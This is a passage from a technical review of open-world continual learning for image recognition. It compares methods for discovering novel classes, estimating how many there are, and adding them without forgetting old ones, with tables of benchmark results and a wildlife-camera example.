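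The rehearsal uses no novel data, but it assumes that novel classes will differ from the known ones about as much as the known ones differ from each other. This holds on CUB, where both are bird species from the same list. A camera that rehearsed with zebra, buffalo, elephant and lion would learn thresholds suited to large differences and might well merge mountain zebra with plains zebra. The method also gives equal weight to wrongly accepting novel pictures and wrongly rejecting known ones. That is reasonable when novel pictures are common, as in these tests, but in the earlier base-rate example false rejections far outnumbered real discoveries.

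### What PACO's results show

Tang and colleagues do not compare PACO with TALON, but both methods have published results with DINO features. PACO reached 49.7 per cent on CUB and 49.9 on Stanford Cars, while TALON reached 43.6 and 37.0. PACO also led on pets, food and CIFAR-100. TALON scored higher on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, but its test was easier because Wu and colleagues list 80 of the classes as known and Tang and colleagues only 50. TALON also led on CIFAR-10, where its averages imply that pictures of known classes made up about 43 per cent of the stream, compared with a third in PACO's test.

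The category counts, with DINO features except where noted, were as follows.

| System | Categories on CUB (200 species) | Accuracy | Categories on Cars (196 models) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILE, 16 signs | 924 | 31.9% | 896 | 27.5% |
| PHE, 16 signs | 318 | 37.6% | 709 | 31.8% |
| TALON, CLIP features | 153 | 45.5% | 299 | 53.5% |
| PACO | 194 | 49.7% | 367 | 49.9% |

PACO found 194 categories on CUB, close to the correct number, but it put half of the pictures in the wrong category. A system can get nearly the right total by splitting some species and merging others.

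Careful decisions seem to matter less than good features in PACO, although Tang and colleagues conclude that they matter as much. In ablations, tests that remove one part at a time, accuracy fell from 49.7 to 46.6 per cent on CUB and from 49.9 to 47.1 on cars without the routing step. Keeping the birth threshold fixed lowered it by about 2.5 points on each. Without the margin training that shapes the features, accuracy fell much further, to 23.7 per cent on CUB and 14.6 on cars. Adding PACO's calibrated decision rule to other systems raised accuracy by 2.7 points on CUB and 2.9 on cars for PHE, but by only 0.4 and 1.3 for AGE, which models each category as an expanding Gaussian. The 0.4-point gain could easily be chance, because PACO's own accuracy on CUB had a standard deviation of 1.1 points over five runs with different random seeds.

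PACO remains sensitive to the order of arrival. On Stanford Cars, its memory started with the 98 known models, and the stream contained 98 novel ones. PACO opened 180 new categories in the first tenth of the stream, when it had few examples of any new model to compare with, and only 89 in the rest. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate early decision influences later ones, because PACO updates its memory immediately and never revisits an assignment.

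## Grouping and labelling unfamiliar inputs

Camera owners rarely need answers as fast as PACO gives them. If the software stores a month of pictures first, it can compare them all before forming any category, so the order in which the animals appeared no longer affects the result.

*Category Discovery* (He, Liu and Han, 2025), a survey of this work, distinguishes two basic versions of the task. In both, the system has some labelled pictures, from a set of classes $\mathcal{Y}_L$, and some unlabelled ones, whose true classes form a set $\mathcal{Y}_U$. Novel category discovery assumes that the two sets have no class in common, so every unlabelled picture belongs to a new class. Generalized category discovery, which Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) defined in a paper of that name, allows unlabelled pictures from both known and novel classes.

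For the camera, the first version would work only if someone had already removed every picture of a zebra, buffalo, elephant or lion. The detector in the earlier base-rate example could not do this sorting, since about 85 per cent of the pictures it flagged showed known species. The second version needs only the month's unsorted pictures.

### Learning features and forming groups

A method for either version needs features that place pictures of one class close together, a rule for assigning pictures to groups, and an estimate of the number of groups. Vaze and colleagues take their features from a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels, then fine-tune its last block on the labelled and unlabelled pictures together.

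Part of this training needs no labels. The software makes two altered copies of each picture, with features $z_i$ and $z_i'$, and minimises

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_i'/\tau)}{\sum_{n \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_n/\tau)}$$

where $n$ runs over the other pictures in the batch and $\tau$ is a constant. This pulls the two copies together and pushes other pictures away. A second loss does the same for labelled pictures, except that it pulls together all pictures with the same label. The first loss gets a weight of 0.65 and the second 0.35.

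Their tests on CIFAR-100, with 80 known and 20 novel classes, show why the method needs both. Accuracy is again the share of pictures placed in the right group after matching.

| Version | Known classes | Novel classes |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained features, no further training | 52.2% | 50.8% |
| Trained without labels | 54.1% | 53.7% |
| Trained with labels only | 72.2% | 35.0% |
| Trained with both losses | 78.3% | 56.6% |
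| Both losses, and labelled pictures fixed in their groups | 76.2% | 66.5% |

Training on labels alone improved results on the known classes by 20 points but worsened them on the novel classes by almost 16 points, probably because the network learned the differences that separate known classes and neglected others. The full system trains on the novel pictures before grouping them, which a system that must respond to each picture as it arrives cannot do.

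The method in the last row of the table is a modified k-means. It starts with one mean for each known class and adds more means from the unlabelled pictures. Labelled pictures always stay with their own class.

Many recent methods instead train a classifier with one output for every class, known or novel. The outputs for known classes learn from labels, while those for novel classes learn largely from pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions treated as correct. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* that these classifiers get better results than plain clustering but have a strong tendency to place novel pictures in known classes.

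### Estimating the number of classes

Both approaches need the number of groups in advance. Most methods assume it is given, an assumption *ProtoGCD* (2025) calls unrealistic. Vaze and colleagues estimate the number from the labelled pictures.

1. Choose a candidate number $k$, no smaller than the number of labelled classes and no larger than 1,000.
2. Run ordinary k-means with $k$ groups on all the pictures, ignoring the labels.
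3. Look only at the labelled pictures. Match each class to at most one group so that as many of these pictures as possible are in the right group, and count the rest as errors.
4. Repeat with other values of $k$ and keep the one with the highest accuracy. Brent's method, a search that closes in on a maximum without testing every value, chooses the candidates.

Suppose the camera has 100 labelled pictures of each of its four species, and the unlabelled pictures also include aardvarks, porcupines and leopards. With $k = 4$, seven species have to share four groups. If zebra and buffalo end up together, at most 300 of the 400 labelled pictures count as correct. With $k = 7$, every species can have its own group and all 400 count as correct. With $k = 10$, the zebras might split 60 to 40 and the buffalo 70 to 30, which leaves 330 correct.

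The score therefore peaks at the right number in this example, but $k = 6$ could score just as high, because all 400 labelled pictures would still be in the right place if aardvarks and porcupines shared a group. The procedure never checks the novel groups and assumes that they are about as fine-grained as the known classes. Vaze and colleagues openly accept this assumption, since in their view the labels define the system of categories.

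The published estimates, with the classes that the system had to discover shown separately, were as follows.

| Dataset | True number | Estimate | Error | Error on novel classes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 9 | −10% | −20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | 109 | +9% | +18% |
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 231 | +16% | +31% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 230 | +17% | +35% |
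| Herbarium 19 (pressed plants) | 683 | 520 | −24% | −48% |

The percentages are calculated from the counts. Vaze and colleagues print errors of 15 and 28 per cent for cars and plants, which do not match their own counts. The usual error figure understates how far off the estimates are, because it includes the classes the system already knew, which were half of the total in most of these datasets. For plants, the estimate allowed for only 179 of the 342 unknown species.

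Herbarium 19 has many species with few specimens, and rare classes are easy to miss. *Towards Open-Set Object Detection and Discovery* (2022) reports estimates of the number of classes that were 20 to 40 per cent too low for objects cut out of larger scenes, and finds that both of its estimators tended to miss classes with few examples. Estimates can also be very accurate. On three collections of short texts sorted by the user's intent, *Unleashing the Potential of Model Bias for Generalized Category Discovery* (2024) reports average estimates of 77.7 for 77 classes, 64 for 64 and 148 for 150.

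A wrong class count affects the grouping itself. *Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) replaced the true number of new classes with an estimate based on the silhouette score, which measures how much closer each point lies to its own group than to the nearest other group. Average accuracy over all classes on CIFAR-100 fell by about 5.7 points. *Consistent Supervised-Unsupervised Alignment for Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) found that underestimating the number of classes badly hurt accuracy on new ones, while overestimating it did less harm, so its method makes several estimates during training and keeps the largest. Extra groups can stay almost empty, but with too few groups, some classes have to share one.

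### Batches that arrive in stages

In continual generalized category discovery, a system first trains on labelled pictures of some classes, then receives a series of unlabelled batches, called stages. Each batch mixes pictures of earlier classes with pictures of new ones, and the system cannot keep old data. In the usual CIFAR-100 test, 50 classes come with labels and each of five stages adds ten more.

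Classifiers do badly here without special measures. After the five stages, SimGCD, a standard method for a single batch, was 48 per cent accurate on the earlier classes and 5 per cent accurate on the ten newest. This imbalance arises because known classes were trained directly on correct labels, while new ones depend on weaker signals from unlabelled data. Safaei and Patel (2026), in *Video Generalized Category Discovery*, describe the same problem in recognising actions on video, where blur and background frames make the weak signals even noisier.

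If the first aardvark picture scores highest for buffalo, its pseudo-label is "buffalo". Training then moves the aardvark's features towards the buffalo class and adjusts the buffalo output to accept it, so the next aardvark gets an even higher buffalo score. Xiong, Lai and Wang (2026), in *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery*, point out that such errors build up over stages because the system cannot go back to earlier pictures and correct them.

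The usual test can hide part of this damage, because matching groups to classes may rename a known output. If the "buffalo" output contains mostly aardvarks, the matching can count it as the aardvark group. When Wang and colleagues kept the names of known outputs fixed, the accuracy of one SimGCD version on novel plant species in Herbarium 19 fell from 38.3 to 12.6 per cent. The effect was zero or small on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-100 and CUB, three of the datasets in the continual tests below.

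A common countermeasure, used by SimGCD, rewards the network for spreading its predictions evenly over all classes, known and novel. This suits a benchmark whose classes are equally common, but at a waterhole where nearly every animal is a buffalo, it would push the network to put buffalo pictures into the new categories.

### Fixed targets for every class

Most continual methods adjust their classifier's weights at every stage, so the point towards which zebra pictures should move shifts whenever new species arrive. Han, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *GOAL*, fix these targets before training starts. Each class gets a direction in feature space, and the directions form an equiangular tight frame, the arrangement that spreads $K$ directions as far apart as possible. For any two different classes,

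$$p_k \cdot p_j = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With four classes, the cosine between any two directions is −1/3, and the directions point to the corners of a tetrahedron. With 100 classes, it is about −0.01, so any two directions are almost at right angles. Han and colleagues chose this arrangement because networks trained for a long time on balanced, labelled data tend to reach it by themselves, a phenomenon called neural collapse.

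During the labelled stage, GOAL assigns each known class a direction in feature space and trains the network to align the features of that class's pictures with it. When an unlabelled batch arrives, GOAL runs k-means on it and uses the groups least similar to the known classes to initialise the classifier's new outputs. It then takes the 70 per cent of pictures with the most certain predictions, groups them, matches the groups to unused directions, and trains the features towards those directions, while keeping the older classes' directions fixed.

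Han and colleagues tested the effect of this alignment by removing it from their system. Averaged over four datasets and all stages, alignment raised accuracy from 78.4 to 83.2 per cent on the originally labelled classes and from 52.4 to 58.4 per cent on classes discovered later.

On CIFAR-100, the gains reported for GOAL over Happy, the strongest earlier method, are hard to interpret because the two methods' figures divide the classes differently. The gains are 11.4 points for old classes and only 2.6 for new ones. After the last stage, GOAL scored 79.2 per cent on old classes, 43.8 on new ones and 61.5 overall. The overall figure is the plain average of the other two, so each group must contain 50 of the 100 classes. Happy's figures are 61.0, 51.3 and 60.0, which fit only if "old" covers 90 classes and "new" the last ten. GOAL's old classes are therefore the ones that once had labels, while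 Happy's include 40 that it had to discover. The same mismatch affects the reported fall in forgetting, from 29.4 to 11.8 points. Overall accuracy does not depend on the division, and GOAL's average lead in overall accuracy was 3.1 points.

GOAL also requires the total number of classes, $K$, in advance, because $K$ determines the angles. Han and colleagues leave an expandable version for future work. In the camera example, someone would have to reserve seven directions before the first aardvark appeared.

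### Virtual categories for ambiguous pictures

Xiong and colleagues try to stop wrong pseudo-labels from doing harm in the first place. Their system runs two versions of the network, a teacher and a student, on differently altered copies of each picture. It treats a picture as ambiguous if the two networks choose different classes, or if the teacher's two highest probabilities are too close:

$$\frac{p_{\text{1st}} - p_{\text{2nd}}}{p_{\text{2nd}}} < 0.15$$

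If an aardvark gets 0.42 for buffalo and 0.38 for porcupine, the ratio is 0.105 and the picture is ambiguous, with buffalo and porcupine as its candidates. Ordinary pseudo-labelling would train it as a buffalo. Xiong and colleagues give it a temporary "virtual" category $v$ of its own, whose classifier weights come from a small learned layer, and minimise

$$\ell = \log \sum_{i \notin \text{candidates}} \exp(l_i - l_v)$$

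where $l_i$ is the picture's score for class $i$. The sum leaves out buffalo and porcupine, so training pushes the picture away from zebra, elephant and lion without pulling it towards either candidate. The picture can still improve the features, and the choice between the candidates can wait.

On two datasets, Xiong and colleagues report results for their own method and for Happy using the same split of classes. The known classes in this table are those labelled at the start, and the results are from the end of the last stage.

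| Dataset | Method | Known classes | Classes discovered later | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Happy | 76.6% | 27.4% | 52.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Virtual categories | 76.0% | 30.5% | 53.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | Happy | 92.4% | 57.6% | 75.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | Virtual categories | 91.9% | 61.6% | 76.7% |

The method gained three to four points on discovered classes and lost about half a point on known ones. However, the full system also includes a second component, which trains each picture to resemble its nearest neighbours and their neighbours. On Tiny ImageNet, average accuracy on discovered classes was 35.2 per cent with neither component, 35.1 with virtual categories alone and 40.2 with neighbour training alone. On CIFAR-100, virtual categories alone raised overall accuracy from 69.0 to 70.0 per cent, and the two components together raised it to 71.3. Changing the threshold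 from 0.15 to 0.07 or 0.3 lowered the full system's accuracy to below 69 per cent, slightly worse than with neither component.

GOAL and virtual categories may not be the best available approaches. *Continual Generalized Category Discovery* reports 73.1 per cent on CIFAR-100 after the last stage, compared with 61.5 per cent for GOAL and 61.3 per cent for virtual categories. All three results used 50 labelled classes and five stages of ten, and *Continual Generalized Category Discovery* also estimated the number of new classes. No single experiment has compared all three methods, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

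In all of these tests, the system still receives a good deal of information about class boundaries. It is given the start of each stage and can count on finding new classes in it, and many methods are also given the number of new classes. A warden who collects the memory card once a month would create stages naturally, but the system would not be given the number of new species that month, which could be three or none.

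### Asking a person about a few pictures

The methods described so far label new classes without human help. COUQ, the method in *Uncertainty Quantification in Continual Open-World Learning* (Rios, Sydir and colleagues, 2024), can ask a person a small number of questions. It leaves a pretrained network unchanged and describes each known class by the main directions in which its features vary. To compare a picture with class $j$, it rebuilds the picture's features from that class's directions alone and measures the error $e_j(x)$, which is large if the picture does not belong to the class. A new class gets its own set of directions, and the existing sets don't change.

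For each unlabelled batch, COUQ works in rounds:

1. It scores every picture by its smallest error over the known classes. A person labels a few of the high-scoring pictures, and these labels train a small classifier that assigns the other likely novel pictures to new classes.
2. It computes a new score, the smallest error for a known class divided by the error for the picture's provisional new class $m$:

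$$S(x) = \frac{\min_j e_j(x)}{e_m(x)}$$

3. For each new class, the fifth of pictures with the highest scores get pseudo-labels. The person labels some of the pictures whose scores are neither clearly high nor clearly low.
4. It updates the new classes with all these labels and starts another round.

A picture of an aardvark with an error of 6 for buffalo and 2 for the provisional aardvark class scores 6/2 = 3, so it is probably an aardvark. A picture of a zebra in fog with an error of 3 for zebra and 5 for aardvark scores 3/5 = 0.6, so it probably belongs to a known class. A picture with an error of 4 for both scores 4/4 = 1, and a person's answer about it may well be the most useful.

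*CONCLAD* (Rios, Ndiour and colleagues, 2024) describes a method similar to COUQ and explains how it finds ambiguous pictures. The method sets a threshold two standard deviations above the mean score of held-out pictures from earlier stages, and requests labels for pictures whose scores are close to it. The rounds stop when no picture scores above the threshold.

COUQ, asking questions about 1.25 per cent of the pictures, separated novel from known pictures with an average AUROC of 0.847 across five datasets and three pretrained networks. A version that formed the new classes with k-means and asked no questions reached 0.791, and the best earlier detector that asked none reached about 0.71. incDFM, which is closely related to that earlier detector, did well when each stage introduced one new class, because every flagged picture could then take the same label. When several new classes arrived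 at once, it grouped them together and did worse.

In CONCLAD's tests, pseudo-labels contributed more than the choice of which pictures to ask about. Training without pseudo-labels lowered AUROC by an average of 16.8 points on a scale of 100. Asking about the most clearly novel pictures instead of the ambiguous ones lowered it by 2.4 points, and asking about random pictures lowered it by 3.9.

Learning the new classes was harder than detecting them. COUQ's classifier averaged 65.7 per cent accuracy when people labelled 2.5 to 5 per cent of the images, compared with 77.0 per cent for a classifier trained with every label. With one of the three networks, the gap was 1.5 percentage points on satellite images but more than 21 on plant species.

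Asking about 1.25 per cent of a month's 10,000 camera pictures means 125 questions, which a warden could answer in an hour or so. But a third of the pictures in these tests were novel. If only one in a hundred were novel, many of the questions would probably be about known animals, and there might be none about some new species.

### Whether new classes need human labels

*OpenCML* (Parmar and Thakur, 2025) sorts short texts, such as requests to a bank's chatbot, and names new classes without human involvement. It rejects texts that fit no known class, groups them, and extracts a keyword from each group as its name. Over four rounds of learning, its highest average accuracy was 82.5 per cent and its lowest accuracy was 65.9 per cent. Texts are easier to name this way because a request about local events probably contains the word "events". A picture of an aardvark contains no words, so its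 name has to come from a person or from a model that links pictures to language.

Kim and colleagues hold that labels for novel classes generally require people, since the right label depends on the user's purpose and unchecked errors spread into later learning. High scores for methods without a person do not refute the point about purpose, because experimenters compute those scores by using hidden labels to match each group to a true class, which supplies the names. In practice, someone would have to look at each group and name it. That takes one answer per group instead of one per picture, so the 50 new classes of CIFAR-100 would need only about 50 answers.

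One name per group works only if the groups are nearly pure. After the last stage on CIFAR-100, GOAL placed 43.8 per cent of the pictures from discovered classes correctly, so more than half of them would get the wrong name even if the warden named every group perfectly. COUQ's results support the second point to some extent, because its classifier remained 11 points below the one with full labels. They also suggest that labelling only a small share of the pictures gives much of the benefit. Jafarzadeh and colleagues' robot only has to recognise objects it has met before, so it could do without names, but a group that mixes two kinds of object would mislead it as much as it would mislead the warden.

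## Adding a class without losing the old ones

Suppose the warden has gone through the folder of rejected pictures and labelled 30 of them "aardvark". The software could give its last layer a fifth output and train on these 30 pictures alone, which would cause the forgetting described earlier. Part of the damage occurs in the last layer, even if the features do not change. One training step on an aardvark picture $x$, with step size $\eta$, changes the score of class $k$ for any other picture $x'$ by

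$$\Delta z_k(x') = \eta\,(y_k - p_k)\,\bigl(\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x') + 1\bigr)$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for aardvark and 0 for every other class, and $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ for $x$. Unless the two pictures have nearly opposite features, the step raises the aardvark score of $x'$ and lowers its other scores. Take a buffalo picture whose features have a product of 0.5 with the aardvark's. If the five classes start at 20 per cent each and $\eta$ is 0.1, one step raises the buffalo picture's aardvark score by 0.12 and lowers its buffalo score by 0.03. The steps shrink as the classifier becomes sure of its aardvarks, but no training picture ever pushes the other way. The result is recency bias, a tendency to answer with the classes learned last.

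Training the deeper layers as well makes the forgetting worse. In *Learning to Prompt Knowledge Transfer for Open-World Continual Learning*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured the combined effect on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes. A pretrained network fine-tuned on one task after another ended with 40 per cent accuracy, against 86 per cent for a network trained on all the classes together.

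A third difficulty is separating new classes from old ones without any data from the old ones. Kim and colleagues call this inter-task class separation, and it would remain even if the network forgot nothing. For example, dark skin separates aardvarks from zebras but not from buffalo, and the system can't learn this from 30 aardvark pictures alone.

### Replaying old examples

The most direct remedy is to keep some old pictures and train on them alongside the new ones. Gupta and colleagues write the objective as

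$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{stored}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Replay helps with all three difficulties, since the stored buffalo pictures push their own scores back up, keep useful features in place and show where the border lies. It does not remove recency bias when 20 old pictures per class face hundreds of new ones. A method called BiC therefore sets aside some stored pictures to learn a scale and an offset that bring the scores of old and new classes back into line.

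If the store of pictures grows with each new class, it takes up more space and each round of training uses more pictures. A store of fixed size holds fewer pictures of each class as classes are added. With 2,000 pictures, it can hold 500 per class for four classes, 20 for 100 classes and two for 1,000.

Storing features instead of pictures saves space, but the saved features can train only the last layer, and they become outdated if the deeper layers change. Generating old examples with another network avoids storage, but that network must also learn new classes without forgetting old ones. *Breaking Forgetting* (2025) avoids this second forgetting problem by never updating its image generator, which has about 110 million weights. It generates pictures of a class and averages their features into a prototype. At four bytes per weight, the generator takes up about 440 megabytes, regardless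 of the number of classes.

### Penalising changes to important weights

A second remedy keeps no old data and instead discourages changes to the weights on which the old classes depend most. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

$$\sum_k \Omega_k\,\bigl(\theta_k - \theta_k^{\text{old}}\bigr)^2$$

Here $\theta_k$ is a weight, $\theta_k^{\text{old}}$ is its value before the new class arrived, and $\Omega_k$ is its estimated importance. The best-known methods of this kind, such as elastic weight consolidation (EWC), differ mainly in how they estimate importance. Distillation, a related technique, penalises changes in the network's outputs instead of its weights. But it has to compare those outputs on aardvark pictures, so it controls the network's behaviour on buffalo only indirectly.

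Memory use does not grow with the number of classes, because the system stores one old value and one importance per weight. However, the network becomes less able to learn as earlier tasks accumulate. If the new data pull a weight from 0 towards 1 with strength $h$, and the accumulated importance holds it at 0 with strength $\Omega$, the weight settles at $h/(h+\Omega)$. When every earlier task adds an importance equal to $h$, the weight reaches 0.5 after one earlier task, 0.1 after nine and 0.01 after ninety-nine.

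Penalties also don't supply the missing border, which may explain their poor results when classes share one classifier. In Li, Yang and colleagues' tests with a small network trained from scratch, EWC reached 34 per cent accuracy on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, against 73 per cent for joint training. A similar method, MAS, reached 30 per cent with that network but 77 per cent with a large pretrained one, so the starting network evidently mattered far more than the choice of penalty.

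### Reserving or adding capacity

The software can also give each new class its own weights. Progressive neural networks add a whole network for every task and connect it to all the earlier ones, so ten tasks need 45 sets of connections and a hundred need 4,950. Other methods learn a mask that switches parts of one shared network on or off. A mask takes one bit per weight, or 12.5 megabytes per task for a network with 100 million weights. Gupta and colleagues point out that some of these methods need someone to supply the task number for each picture so the system can use the right part. SHELS, which freezes important weights, and CN-DPM, which adds expert networks, avoid this requirement in different ways.

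*HydraCIL* (2026) keeps one pretrained network frozen and adds only a small classifier, called a head, for each task. It stores several prototypes for each class and uses them to choose the head. The border problem then recurs in that choice, because the head for zebra, buffalo, elephant and lion cannot correctly classify a picture of an aardvark.

A model that reserves capacity for new classes doesn't need to grow until the reserve runs out. *Selective Backpropagation for Efficient Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) allocates part of the feature list to each round of learning, and compares pictures with prototypes only on the features allocated so far. If each class took five features out of 512, the list would be full after 102 classes. The designer therefore has to fix the number of classes in advance, as with GOAL.

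### Freezing the features and storing a summary per class

A pretrained network may already produce features that separate animals it was never trained to classify. The software can then keep the network's weights fixed and add the average of the aardvark features as a new prototype. The zebra prototype does not change, so there is no forgetting in the usual sense and no recency bias.

One average ignores how the pictures of a class vary. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, also store each class's scatter matrix $S_k$, the unnormalised version of its covariance, and classify by a form of Mahalanobis distance. A covariance estimated from a few pictures is unreliable, so they blend it with one shared by all classes:

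$$\Sigma_k^{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma_{\text{shared}} + \alpha\,\Sigma_k + \lambda I$$

The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the matrix invertible. On a set of 200 classes, average accuracy was 78.7 per cent with only each class's own covariance, 85.2 with only the shared covariance, and 86.6 with a blend of the two at $\alpha = 0.1$. TAP then combines this classifier with one based on the class names, which added about 1.5 points.

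Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Branch is What You Need for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning*, recover the missing border without storing a picture. Their method, VIS, expands the features of picture $i$ into a list $h_i$ of 15,001 numbers by a fixed formula. It records a target list $y_i$, with +1 for the picture's own class and −1 for all others, and keeps three running sums:

$$G = \sum_i h_i h_i^\top, \qquad Q = \sum_i h_i y_i^\top, \qquad s = \sum_i h_i$$

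The classifier's weights then follow directly, for constants $\lambda$ and $C$:

$$W = (\lambda I + C\,G)^{-1}\, C\,Q$$

When the aardvark class is added, every old picture should count as −1 for it, so the aardvark column of $Q$ starts as $-s$. The formula gives the same weights as if all the pictures were available at once. VIS adjusts its features only on the first group of classes, then keeps the features fixed.

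The two methods have very different storage costs. The following figures assume four bytes per number for all sums and averages.

| What the system keeps | Per class | 1,000 classes | 100,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average of 512 numbers | 2 KB | 2 MB | 0.2 GB |
| VIS's three sums | 60 KB, plus a fixed 0.9 GB | 0.96 GB | 6.9 GB |
| TAP's average and scatter matrix | 1.05 MB | 1.05 GB | 105 GB |
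| 20 uncompressed pictures, 224 pixels square | 3 MB | 3 GB | 301 GB |

Compressed pictures might take a tenth of the space listed in the last row, which would be less than TAP's matrices take. Summaries may therefore save no memory in a system with many classes and few pictures of each, although they still avoid keeping the images.

Crowding separately lowers accuracy as classes are added. Suppose a picture has one chance in 10,000 of lying closer to any given wrong class than to its own, independently for each class. With 1,000 classes the system gets about 90 per cent of pictures right, and with 10,000 classes about 37 per cent. Real mistakes cluster among look-alikes, so the decline should be less regular, but it still appears in tests. In Hu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, a classifier with one average per class had a mean accuracy of 84.2 per cent over ten stages and 76.6 per cent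 at the end. None of its weights changed between stages, so the extra classes alone caused the drop.

### How close this comes to joint training

Hu and colleagues started every method from the same pretrained network, CLIP, and added the classes in ten steps. These are some of the accuracies after the last step.

| Dataset | One average per class | RanPAC, a formula-based classifier | VIS | CODA-Prompt, which keeps training small add-ons |
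|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 76.6% | 83.2% | 85.3% | 73.4% |
| CUB (birds) | 77.5% | 80.5% | 82.0% | 63.0% |
| Stanford Cars | 86.9% | 90.0% | 91.4% | 66.5% |
| Aircraft | 48.1% | 60.3% | 66.5% | 27.7% |
| ObjectNet | 40.1% | 45.4% | 48.1% | 34.1% |

Even the simplest prototype method beat continued training of add-ons on all five datasets. In its own tests, TAP came within two points of VIS on each of them. It also beat methods that replay 20 pictures per class, by 1.2 points on aircraft and 4.6 on scenes. On one dataset it finished training in under three minutes, compared with 29 and 40 minutes for two other methods that adapt the network.

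Momeni and Liu (2025), in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*, conclude from a survey that methods built on large pretrained models can now match joint training on both text and images. That conclusion does not extend to representing each class by a single average, which trailed VIS by 4 to 18 points in the table. It also depends on whether joint training covers the whole network or only the last layer. VIS matches joint training of its own last layer by construction, but retraining the whole network on all the pictures might produce better features, especially for aircraft.

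*Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) tests the harder case, in which the network keeps learning. After each stage, its method estimates how far the old classes have moved in feature space and corrects their stored summaries. The best version averaged 81.2 per cent over four datasets, against 82.2 for joint training. Without the correction, the same version reached only 71.8 per cent.

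Whether to update the pretrained features probably depends on how well they fit the new classes. *Freeze and Cluster* (2025) found that in category discovery without stored examples, continual training did not improve the features and could make them worse.

### Learning from a handful of pictures

After detecting a new class, the system usually has few examples of it. If the features of a class vary around their true average with a total variance $V$, the expected squared distance between that average and the average of $n$ pictures is $V/n$. A prototype made from one aardvark picture is as far off as a typical aardvark picture, and one made from five has a fifth of that squared error. Five pictures give even less information about how the class varies, since they can show variation in at most four directions out of 512.

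Few-shot methods therefore rely heavily on earlier training. *Unlocking Prototype Potential* (2026), which freezes the network and adjusts only the prototypes, found that networks pretrained without labels on large, varied collections handled new classes much better than one trained with labels on ImageNet. As with detection, pretraining can make test scores misleading. *Few-shot Class-Incremental Learning via Generative Co-Memory Regularization* (2026) notes that pretraining on ImageNet leaks information into tests on MiniImageNet, because MiniImageNet is a subset of ImageNet.

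Yujie Li's doctoral thesis at Leiden, *Open-world Continual Learning via Knowledge Transfer* (2026), brings together three systems that combine detecting new classes with continual learning.

**Pro-KT** (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the pretrained network unchanged and learns a set of prompts for each task, so its bank of prompts keeps growing. A prompt is a short list of learned vectors that the system attaches to a picture's features before they enter the network. Every prompt has a key, and each new picture receives the prompts from any task whose keys it matches best.

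Pro-KT sets a threshold for detecting novel inputs in each task by averaging the training images' highest class scores and multiplying the result by a constant. It uses the matching task's threshold when given a task number, and the latest threshold otherwise. On the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, it classified 84.1 per cent of images from known classes correctly, two points below joint training. Its detection AUROC was 0.93 with task numbers and 0.91 without them. On five very different datasets learned one after another, removing the task numbers lowered AUROC more, from 0.89 to 0.83, so knowing the task boundaries helped more when the tasks were less alike.

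**PEAK** extends the idea to a few labelled pictures per class. The original paper, *Improving Open-world Continual Learning under the Constraints of Scarce Labeled Data* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), calls it OFCL. PEAK also attaches learned vectors to its inputs, and it surrounds every known class with a sphere. The centre is the class average $c_k$, and the radius comes from the pictures of the other classes in the same task:

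$$r_k = q_\sigma\bigl(\{\,\text{dist}(c_k, \phi(x)) - m \,\}\bigr)$$

where $m$ is a margin and $q_\sigma$ picks a quantile. If the other pictures lie 3.0, 3.4 and 4.1 from the aardvark centre, the margin is 0.5 and the quantile picks the smallest value, the radius is 2.5. A picture outside the sphere of its nearest class counts as novel. This rule assumes that new classes arrive in groups. If aardvarks were the only new species that month, the formula would have no other pictures from which to compute a radius.

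PEAK also groups novel inputs that lie close together, gives each group a temporary label and a sphere, and treats isolated inputs as noise. If people later label a class whose sphere overlaps a temporary one, PEAK merges the two. Porcupine pictures rejected in week four could then contribute to the porcupine class in week eight.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested PEAK on CUB, starting with 100 well-documented bird species and then adding ten tasks of ten species, with five pictures of each. PEAK ended at 68.9 per cent, ahead of 64.6 for the next best method. Pro-KT fell from 82.9 to 47.7 per cent, which suggests that its prompts need many more examples. On MiniImageNet, PEAK ended at 87.1 per cent. In the paper's ablation tests, however, the same full system scores 63.8 per cent on CUB and 65.2 on MiniImageNet, and the paper does not explain the difference.

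Detection was much weaker than classification. PEAK's AUROC was 0.70 on CUB and 0.76 on MiniImageNet. PEAK accepted about 70 per cent of novel pictures as known, so most examples of a new species would never reach the learning step. Li, Wang and colleagues report that the spheres for all 200 bird species occupy 0.048 megabytes and that this storage grows in proportion to the number of classes. That leaves 240 bytes per class, enough for only about 60 numbers, so the figure probably leaves something out or describes heavily compressed centres.

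**HoliTrans** (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring Open-world Continual Learning with Knowns-Unknowns Knowledge Transfer*) is closer to VIS. It adapts a pretrained network on the first task only, then expands the features with a fixed random formula and keeps running sums. To set its threshold, it generates "known" points around each prototype and "novel" points between pairs of prototypes, then searches for the cut-off that best separates the two groups. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of classes, from 4,005 for 90 classes to 499,500 for 1,000. The printed algorithm also mixes the generated points with the task's test set before the search, which, if taken literally, would let real novel inputs influence the threshold.

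The tests used ample labelled data, and the same novel classes could come back in later rounds.

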